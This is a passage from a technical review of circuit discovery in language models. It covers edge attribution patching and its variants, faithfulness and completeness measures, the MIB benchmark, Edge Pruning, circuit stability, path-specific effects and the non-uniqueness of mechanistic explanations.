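In one control, Zhang and colleagues calculated the offset from the highest-scoring neurons instead of a representative sample. This made the remaining estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled the error for Gemma on the names task. The result matters for checking edge scores because it shows that the errors of high-scoring components can be a poor guide to the errors of the rest.

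### Checking the scores of a particular model

A researcher can combine these findings in a check that uses far fewer runs than measuring every edge:

1. Score all edges with ordinary gradients or EAP-IG, and rank them by absolute score.
2. Measure the exact effect of the highest-ranked edges and replace their scores with it. This removes edges that only appear important.
3. Measure a random sample of the remaining edges to look for important ones that the scores missed.
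4. If the sample contains any, see what they have in common, and measure more edges of that kind or score them again with a suitable correction.

For GPT-2 small, measuring the top 200 edges and a sample of 300 others on 200 prompt pairs takes 100,000 runs, about 1.5% of the 6.5 million needed for all edges. The sample is needed because an edge whose gradient is near zero never reaches the top of the list, even if its actual effect is large.

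However, even if none of the 300 sampled edges has a large effect, as many as 320 of the remaining 32,291 edges could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is more edges than many published circuits contain. Ruling out ten or more missed edges would take a sample of about 8,400.

It is therefore better to sample more heavily where the known failures occur. Edges into queries and keys are good candidates when the attention weights differ greatly between the two prompts. Edges from the embeddings are good candidates too, since they caused the outliers on the docstring task and the missing connection on subject–verb agreement. Edges that score low with the clean gradient but high with the corrupted one are also worth checking, and finding them takes only one more backward pass.

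Kramár and colleagues suggest a way to cover more components with each run. After measuring the highest-ranked nodes, they patch random subsets of the rest and use the results to bound the size of any effects they have missed. The same idea applies to edges. If patching 100 low-ranked edges together changes the metric a lot, the group needs a closer look. A small change is weaker evidence because opposite effects within the group can cancel, so the groups should be redrawn at random several times.

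## Testing the connections that score highest

An edge score estimates the effect of changing one signal while all the others stay clean. Testing a circuit changes thousands of signals at once, because every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. A circuit chosen by its edge scores can therefore fail even if those scores are perfectly accurate.

### From a ranking to a circuit

The simplest rule keeps every edge whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. Top-$k$ selection instead keeps a fixed number of edges, so that circuits from different methods have the same size. Either rule can keep an edge without keeping a path from it to the metric. In the three-node example, the two edges with the largest absolute scores are $u \to m$ (+4) and $u \to v$ (−3), and neither reaches the metric.

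Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building the circuit greedily, starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that enters a node already in the circuit. After greedy construction, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, remove any edge whose upstream node has no incoming edges or whose downstream node has no outgoing edges.

The table applies both rules to the example. The metric is 1.75 when every edge is clean and 0 when every edge is corrupted, so a circuit's faithfulness is its metric divided by 1.75.

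| Edges allowed | Top-$k$ | Greedy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

With three edges allowed, the greedy rule adds $m \to v$ and then removes it, because no edge in the circuit leads into $m$. Faithfulness also goes up and down as the circuit grows.

A more thorough search does not necessarily help. Among connected sets of three edges, $u \to m \to v \to \mathcal{L}$ has the largest total absolute score, but its faithfulness is −0.43. The scores are calculated as if the direct signal from $u$ to $v$ were clean, whereas this circuit leaves that signal corrupted.

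### Two inputs that back each other up

Suppose nodes $a$ and $b$ feed directly into the metric, and both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric could be $a$ AND $b$, $a$ OR $b$, or $a + b$.

| Metric | Corrupt $a$ only | Corrupt $b$ only | Corrupt both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AND: $ab$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| OR: $a + b - ab$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum: $a + b$ | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each formula is linear in $a$ and in $b$ separately, so the edge scores here equal the exact edge effects. Both OR edges score zero, so a circuit made of high-scoring edges omits them, even though removing both drops the metric to 0. More accurate single-edge scores would not fix this.

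*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these three cases to compare methods. ACDC keeps whichever of the two OR edges it tests second, because the first already carries its corrupted value by then. Chen and colleagues argue that such pairs are one reason circuits differ between runs.

Patching in the opposite direction reverses the problem. If both inputs start corrupted, restoring either OR edge raises the metric by 1, while restoring a single AND edge doesn't change it. Chen and colleagues therefore run a method in both directions. They classify edges found only by corrupting a clean run as AND, edges found only by restoring a corrupted run as OR, and edges found both ways as sums. If the two runs aren't equally strict, some sums are misclassified. In their experiments, OR edges typically joined backup routes for the same function, much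 like the heads that compensated when Wang and colleagues knocked out the copying heads.

EAP-IG can detect an OR pair from one direction. If $a$ and $b$ fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the input changes, the slope with respect to each averages 0.5, and each edge scores −0.5. Two AND edges get the same scores, so you cannot tell from the ranking whether a pair is OR or AND.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

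Let $G$ be the set of all edges and $\mathcal{L}(S)$ the metric when only the edges in $S$ respond to the clean input and all others carry corrupted values. The faithfulness ratio given earlier is then $f(C) = \big(\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)\big) / \big(\mathcal{L}(G) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)\big)$, and its best value is 1. The ratio is unreliable for prompts on which the clean and corrupted metrics are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. For one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that $|1 - f|$ was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 in larger circuits. Values this large usually came from a small denominator rather than a large gap between the outputs of the circuit and the model.

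Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything that matters, including backups. Wang and colleagues' condition is that the circuit and the model should still agree after any part $K$ of the circuit is corrupted in both:

$$\big|\mathcal{L}(C \setminus K) - \mathcal{L}(G \setminus K)\big| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

A circuit with only one OR edge has a faithfulness of 1 but fails this condition. Corrupting that edge lowers the circuit's metric to 0, while the full model's metric stays at 1.

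The number of subsets $K$ grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so Chen and colleagues use a simpler test. They corrupt the whole circuit inside the model and check that $\mathcal{L}(G \setminus C)$ is far from $\mathcal{L}(G)$. A single AND edge passes this test even though its faithfulness is 0, so the test has to be used together with faithfulness.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary edges. Formally, for every edge $e$ in $C$ there should be some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{e\}$ for which

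$$\big|\mathcal{L}(C \setminus K) - \mathcal{L}(C \setminus (K \cup \{e\}))\big|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of backups: removing one OR edge changes nothing until the other is gone too. If minimality only meant having as few edges as possible while staying faithful, it would conflict with completeness, because one OR edge is enough for faithfulness.

All three quantities depend on what replaces the signals outside the circuit. On the names task, replacing a name with a random one tests only part of the task, namely how the model prefers the right name to a random name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) added random noise to GPT-2 small's embeddings and found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise. A faithfulness figure therefore means little unless the study also reports which ablation it used.

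### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, avoids choosing a circuit size by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of them, its two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds edges that help the model give the right answer, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that make that answer less likely. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lowest when circuits behave like the full model, including its errors.

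The tasks are the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the results cover 11 combinations of model and task. A fifth model was trained to implement a known circuit for the names task, so the ranking can be checked directly against that circuit. The table gives the distances for the three combinations on which every method ran. It also gives the area under the curve for the known circuit, where higher is better.

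| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge effects | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Node scores | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Node scores, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
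| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The mask-learning method in this comparison is Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, which trains a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. Its distances are close to those of EAP-IG on the names task, but it needs too much memory for the larger models. EAP-IG performed best on average across all combinations and both scores.

Exact edge effects did surprisingly poorly, and on the known circuit they ranked edges worse than chance. *MIB* suggests two explanations. The first is that the exact method ran on fewer prompts because it is slow. The second is that the effect of corrupting each edge alone may not predict the effect of corrupting many together, as can happen in the AND and OR examples. But mask learning, which considers many edges at once, was not the best method either.

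The distance is also a weak test of small circuits. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50% still scores 0.75, because the complete model counts as the method's largest circuit. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the integral's range. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, nearly five times as many as ACDC kept for the greater-than task.

Node circuits do badly partly because the benchmark counts including a node as including all its outgoing edges, so a node circuit reaches a given size with far fewer components. The comparison shows that selecting edges allows smaller circuits, but it does not show that node scores identify the wrong components.

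The results also depend on the ablation used to compute the scores. For GPT-2 small on the names task, edge attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 with matched prompts, 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with constants chosen to harm the model's performance least. The benchmark evaluates every circuit with matched prompts, which favours scores computed the same way. On the known circuit, where evaluation needs no ablation, average activations did slightly better than matched prompts (0.78 against 0.73).

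### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight more methods from three teams, tested on hidden prompts. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and one mask-learning method. On the names task in GPT-2 small, this average had a performance ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, and both had a distance of 0.03.

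Another team resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples. They also controlled the proportion of positive edges in the circuit and replaced greedy construction with integer programming, which searches over whole sets of edges. Their distances on the names task matched or slightly beat EAP-IG's in all four models. But on multiple choice in Llama, their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

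In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored complete paths from the embeddings to the logits. They extended a path backwards from the output only while its effect stayed above a threshold, then gave each edge the summed scores of the paths through it. The method did well on the names task in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02, but badly in Qwen, with 0.57. They think the search found too few edges in Qwen, which is deeper. In GPT-2 small, the method found 97.5% of the nodes in the published names circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

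### Choosing all the edges together

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that searches directly for a good set of edges. Edge Pruning gives every edge a mask equal to one minus the switch $\alpha_{uv}$ defined earlier, so a mask of 1 keeps the clean signal and a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. It trains all the masks together by gradient descent, rather than taking the slope at a single setting. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, while a penalty pushes the masks towards zero. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

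Training masks jointly handles an OR pair differently from scoring each edge separately. Closing one mask does little damage, but the other edge's slope then grows, so closing both would raise the divergence. Chen and colleagues therefore group mask learning with ACDC as methods that find some but not all OR edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on the names task in GPT-2 small, keeping about 3.4% of the edges. Lower divergence is better.

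| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

With 200 prompts, Edge Pruning took about 130 times as long as edge attribution patching and found a much more faithful circuit. Edge Pruning was faster with 100,000 prompts, but this matters little in practice because the extra prompts did not improve edge attribution patching's results. Edge Pruning's advantage in faithfulness was much smaller on simpler tasks, including a version of the names task with a single sentence template.

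The comparison favours Edge Pruning in one respect, because Edge Pruning trains on the same divergence that the test measures. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG. On *MIB*, which compared mask learning with EAP-IG, the gap was small or favoured EAP-IG. The two results are compatible, because *MIB* used a different mask-learning method and larger circuits dominated its test.

Edge Pruning recovered the known circuits of two small transformers exactly. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, although this took 32 H100 GPUs. A circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated Boolean expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.

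In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by using edge attribution patching to discard edges with very low scores, then running Edge Pruning on the rest. The results are for the names task in GPT-2 small, with about 6% of the edges kept. Accuracy here means agreement with the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand.

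| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning, with slightly lower accuracy. It also kept the four heads that steer attention away from "John". Edge attribution patching alone loses some of these heads when it selects a small circuit. But the filter removes edges that score zero, so it would remove a perfect OR pair before the joint step. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one small model and did not tune the filter's threshold.

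### Stability across prompts, methods and tasks

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, a new sample of prompts should yield roughly the same edges. Researchers usually measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether EAP-IG finds the same edges when the prompts change, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, but it excludes the agreement task, so the two averages are not directly comparable. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 under resampling for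 calling a circuit stable.

The choice of gradient method mattered even more in some cases. On the names task in the instruction-tuned Llama, a variant of EAP-IG found six edges, and averaging the clean and corrupted gradients found nine. The Jaccard index of 0.071 implies that the two circuits shared one edge. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, which is stronger evidence that they were too small than that the model has two ways of doing the task.

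Li and Subramani (2026) tested nodes in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They took the top 10% of nodes by score as each prompt's circuit, then collected the nodes that appeared in at least half of the circuits. With EAP-IG scores, this common set covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

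The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, because the circuits contained much the same MLPs. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Edges between whole components might be more specific than the components themselves, since two tasks can use the same MLP with different inputs, but these experiments did not test that.

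*Beyond Patching* also tests nodes (attention heads and the weight matrices of MLPs). Its method needs no corrupted prompts. It averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights over paraphrases of each prompt, finds the directions that many prompts share, and scores each node by how much it contributes to those directions. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, *Beyond Patching* reports results comparable to or better than those of edge attribution patching and its variants. The ten heads it scored highest for the names task in GPT-2 small all belonged to the published circuit. But averaging over paraphrases builds some consistency into the method, and a stable list of heads does not imply a stable list of connections between them.

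### Noise in the scores or redundancy in the model

If the edge list changes between samples, the scores may be noisy. The model may also have several ways of doing the same task, in which case even perfect scores would give different lists.

There is good evidence that gradient approximation adds variation that the real effects do not have. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for every edge in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For gradient scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

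Better scoring also makes the lists more stable. Wu and colleagues tested edges with a method called CEAP. Where EAP-IG uses the total change in $u$, CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in $u$ during that step:

$$\hat I_{\text{CEAP}}(u \to v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{x_v}\mathcal{L}(z_k) \cdot \big(u(z_{k+1}) - u(z_k)\big)$$

Here $z_0, \dots, z_K$ are evenly spaced inputs from clean to corrupted. In the three-node example, with many steps, the CEAP scores of the two edges out of $m$ add up to +1.92, the same as the score of the edge into $m$. Their EAP-IG scores add up to +1.83. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts per task and compared the resulting circuits in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful, so some of EAP-IG's instability is avoidable.

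The evidence for redundancy comes from the same study, in which Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts were written with several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template, which random noise would not cause. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. In one case, patching a circuit chosen to promote plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another.

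This seems to conflict with the Jaccard index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The studies may differ in how much the wording changed, since Wu and colleagues also found high overlap among some templates. Méloux and colleagues also averaged scores over a mixture of prompts, which can hide differences between templates.

A cut-off can make either problem look worse than it is. If hundreds of edges near the cut-off have almost the same score, a tiny change in the scores replaces many of the selected edges, even if the strongest ones never change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives every edge equal weight and could miss a stable core. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around several values, as they would if the model had several distinct circuits. The researchers note that a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

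Further experiments can help separate the explanations. Larger samples have less sampling noise, so the lists from two samples with the same mix of templates should become more similar as both samples grow. If they don't, a researcher can take two faithful circuits with little overlap and corrupt them in the full model, first separately and then together. If the behaviour survives the loss of either circuit but not both, the model has a backup, and the two lists describe different parts of it.

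## What an edge score shows about a causal mechanism

Even if every sample of prompts gave the same list of edges, we would still have to work out what the list is evidence for. Saying that the connection from $u$ to $v$ "matters" can range from a weak claim that the metric has a nonzero slope with respect to that connection to a strong claim that we know what information $u$ passes to $v$ and how $v$ uses it.

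### Five claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | Moving the signal slightly towards its corrupted value would change the metric | The edge score, from correct code |
| Replacement effect | Replacing the signal completely changes the metric by a stated amount | A run with that edge patched, for each prompt pair |
| Necessity | The behaviour fails without the signal | Replacement on many prompts and with several replacement values, compared with random edges, plus a search for backups |
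| Sufficiency of a set | These edges alone produce the behaviour | A run with every other edge corrupted |
| Account of the computation | The signal carries particular information, which $v$ uses in a particular way | Interventions that change only that information, with predictions made in advance |

The score alone establishes only the first claim. The claims are ordered by how much they commit a researcher to, but a stronger claim does not always imply a weaker one. For example, a sparse feature that is off on the clean prompt can have a large replacement effect but no local sensitivity. An edge can also be sufficient without being necessary, as when the metric is $a$ OR $b$, or necessary without being sufficient, as when it is $a$ AND $b$.

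In the three-node example, the edge $u \to v$ has a score of −3. Its replacement effect is −2, which takes the metric from 1.75 to −0.25. If we define the behaviour as a positive metric, the edge is necessary for it on this prompt pair. The two edges of the path $u \to v \to \mathcal{L}$ are also sufficient, since they give a metric of 3 on their own. But we can't tell from these results that $v$ squares part of its input. To find that out, we would have to test $v$ on several inputs. Inputs of 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0, 3 and 8, whereas a straight line through the first two points would give 6 for the third.

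Removing almost anything from a model can do some damage, so testing whether a circuit is necessary requires a control. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set containing the same number of heads and MLPs. On Boolean logic problems, the same components appeared in most prompts' circuits, yet removing them did little more harm than removing the random set.

A test of whether a circuit is sufficient has to corrupt every edge left out of it. Many studies instead preserve every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this lenient test can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that preserves only the selected edges.

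### A path-specific effect that researchers can compute

In causal inference, a path-specific effect is the effect of a cause along some routes while the other routes behave as if the cause had not changed. Judea Pearl defined such effects in 2001, and the exact edge effect is one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain how a network fits this theory. The prompt represents the external conditions, each activation is a variable that a known function computes from earlier ones, and patching replaces one of those functions with a constant.

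With $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, the exact edge effect in the three-node example is

$$I(u \to v) = \mathcal{L}\big(u(x),\, m(x),\, v(u(x'), m(x))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(u(x),\, m(x),\, v(u(x), m(x))\big).$$

The first term uses both $u(x)$ and $u(x')$, so $u$ must take its clean value for some recipients and its corrupted value for another. In a study of people, this is usually impossible. If $x'$ is taking a drug and $u$ is blood pressure, a patient has one blood pressure with the drug and another without it, but never both at once. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that when a variable must take both values, even a perfect randomised trial of the drug can't determine the path-specific effect. They called such a variable a recanting witness.

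For a network, researchers can solve this by running the model twice and storing both values. Hidden common causes, the other major difficulty with observational data, do not arise either, because nothing outside the graph influences an activation. Researchers can therefore compute the exact edge effect for a given prompt pair without statistical assumptions.

Researchers still have to decide what counts as a variable, what to replace its value with and which outcome to measure, because computation can't settle those choices. *Position* (2026) identifies three assumptions that commonly lie behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the metric reflects the property of interest. It criticises Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit contains every pathway. But Wang and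 colleagues tested completeness directly and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. When they removed certain groups of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value.

### The corrupted input and the metric

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how the replacement value can change the conclusion. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the right option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed.

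This is because these activations are nearly the same for every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model relies on the signal, but there is no evidence that the signal contains information about a particular country.

An edge that carries the same signal on two matched prompts can score high when that signal is replaced with zero, but it scores zero when the signal is replaced with its value from the other prompt. Both scores can be correct, because the first concerns whether the model relies on the signal at all, and the second concerns whether the signal helps the model distinguish the two prompts.

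Even with matched values, an effect may not come from specific information. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require an intermediate answer, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone. In 26 of 32 cases across three models, the model then began its reply with the intermediate answer, such as "France" instead of "Paris". But activations from an unrelated question also removed about 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, so much of the effect may be general disruption. The matching activations raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1, which is better evidence for specific content.

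The choice of metric also hides some effects completely. If an edge raises the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 2, its effect on the logit difference is zero, although the edge may be the reason the model predicts a name at all. Explaining why the model predicts a name requires a different metric, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of a common word like "the".

### Inputs that no prompt produces

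When researchers patch a single edge, the receiving node gets one signal from the corrupted prompt and the rest from the clean one. On the names task, a head may receive information about "Anna" and "Peter" from one source and about "Mary" and "John" from the others. This mixture never occurred in training, so the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model behaves on real text.

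Suppose a node receives $a$ and $b$, and adds $\operatorname{ReLU}(|a-b| - 0.5)$ to the metric. Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so they are equal on each prompt and the node outputs 0. If we patch only $a$, the inputs differ and the node outputs 0.5. The edge's exact effect is therefore +0.5, which is misleading because the node contributes nothing on either prompt. The edge score is 0 because the ReLU is flat at the clean input.

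Li and Janson count such conflicts as one form of the spoofing described earlier. Their measurements suggest that using real activations does not prevent spoofing. For the median head or MLP on the names task, replacing the output with the least harmful constant caused only 18% as much loss as replacing it with activations from randomly drawn prompts. A matched prompt reduces the conflict because most of the information it inserts agrees with the clean prompt, but it cannot remove the conflict over the information that differs.

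It helps to check whether the receiving node's activation after the patch stays within its range on ordinary text. Researchers can also simultaneously patch all the edges that carry the same information, so that the receiver gets a consistent input. If a single edge's effect disappears or changes sign when they do this, the effect probably depended on the conflict between patched and unpatched inputs.

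### The choice of nodes

An edge is direct only relative to the chosen nodes, and that choice can affect a study's main conclusion, such as whether a model appears to use general-purpose or task-specific mechanisms. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLPs were barely specific to their tasks, but when the nodes were individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

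These findings need not conflict, because an MLP can serve every task while different neurons inside it serve different tasks. But a claim such as "this connection is specific to arithmetic" is unclear until the researcher says which kinds of components the connection joins. Sparse features do not resolve this, since circuits of features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as circuits of neurons and varied almost as much from prompt to prompt.

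### Backup components

Patching can also make an important connection look unimportant, because other components compensate for its loss. The best-known case is the names task, where knocking out all three copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then remeasured direct effects and selected the eight heads that now contributed most. Four behaved much like the original copying heads, two attended equally to both names, and two mainly copied the subject, "John".

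Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In one example, they replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18 while the model was recalling a fact. The heads in layer 20 then contributed more to the logit of the model's original answer, and some later MLPs that normally lower that logit lowered it less.

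When researchers measure the exact effect of patching an edge into $v$, everything after $v$ recomputes, so later nodes can compensate for the change. A small effect can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the edge's signal or that it does, but later nodes compensate for its loss. To tell these apart, researchers can record how much each later node contributes directly to the logits before and after the patch. If a node contributes more afterwards, they can hold it at its clean value and patch the edge again. The second result is better evidence of what the edge contributes in ordinary operation, but the first is the relevant one for predicting the effect of removing the edge.

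### Several explanations of one behaviour

Once researchers have chosen the nodes, the inputs and the metric, the exact edge effect has a single correct value, but the behaviour isn't guaranteed to have a single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

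They first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

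The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one idle connection count as two. But two different algorithms both pass a strict causal test, which is a real difficulty. The median number of interpreted circuits also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

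Something similar happens in pretrained models. In the experiment with intermediate answers, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Patching the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common had the same effect. It is then true that the 12 neurons cause the answer, but it is also true that either subset does.

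One reply is that different circuits may be different samples of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different edges, but the edges found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When they trained small models to follow two different rules, their tests detected the difference. This is good evidence that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, but it does not address the 535.8 interpretations of a single circuit.

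A second reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a simple causal model explains a network only if interventions on the two give matching results. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the version researchers usually mean, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own group of variables in the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory also requires an explanation to account for whatever it leaves out. Their 159 matches did not have to meet this requirement.

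That requirement should eliminate some of the rivals, but causal abstraction has its own weaknesses. Researchers need a rule for translating activations into the variables of the simple model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that if the rule can be any nonlinear function, even networks with random weights match an algorithm on more than 80% of interventions. An untrained network has not learned the algorithm, so the match must come from the translation rule. The theory also counts an explanation as either right or wrong. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to compare explanations that are only partly right, as most explanations of language models are.

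Others doubt that uniqueness matters. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but always make the same predictions. The comparison only partly applies to circuits, because two circuits that agree on the prompts used to find them can disagree on new ones. Either circuit may be enough for steering the model on familiar inputs, but researchers who want to anticipate failures on new inputs need to know which one the model uses.

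### Readable circuits in weight-sparse models

A dispute over weight-sparse models shows how this can go wrong even when a circuit is small and easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned which nodes they could fix at their average values while the model still performed the task well. The remaining nodes formed circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of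 the string.

A 2026 replication on models trained on simple stories also found smaller circuits on most tasks, but several were inaccurate descriptions of the model. One test used a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training should not have taught the model this pattern, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that completed the task with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the correct words, needed around 10 nodes.

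In another case, a head in the original model attended strongly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still did the task without this selective attention because its remaining nodes were active only on names.

Pruning could also select a circuit that followed the wrong rule. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people, and every prompt used for pruning had one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

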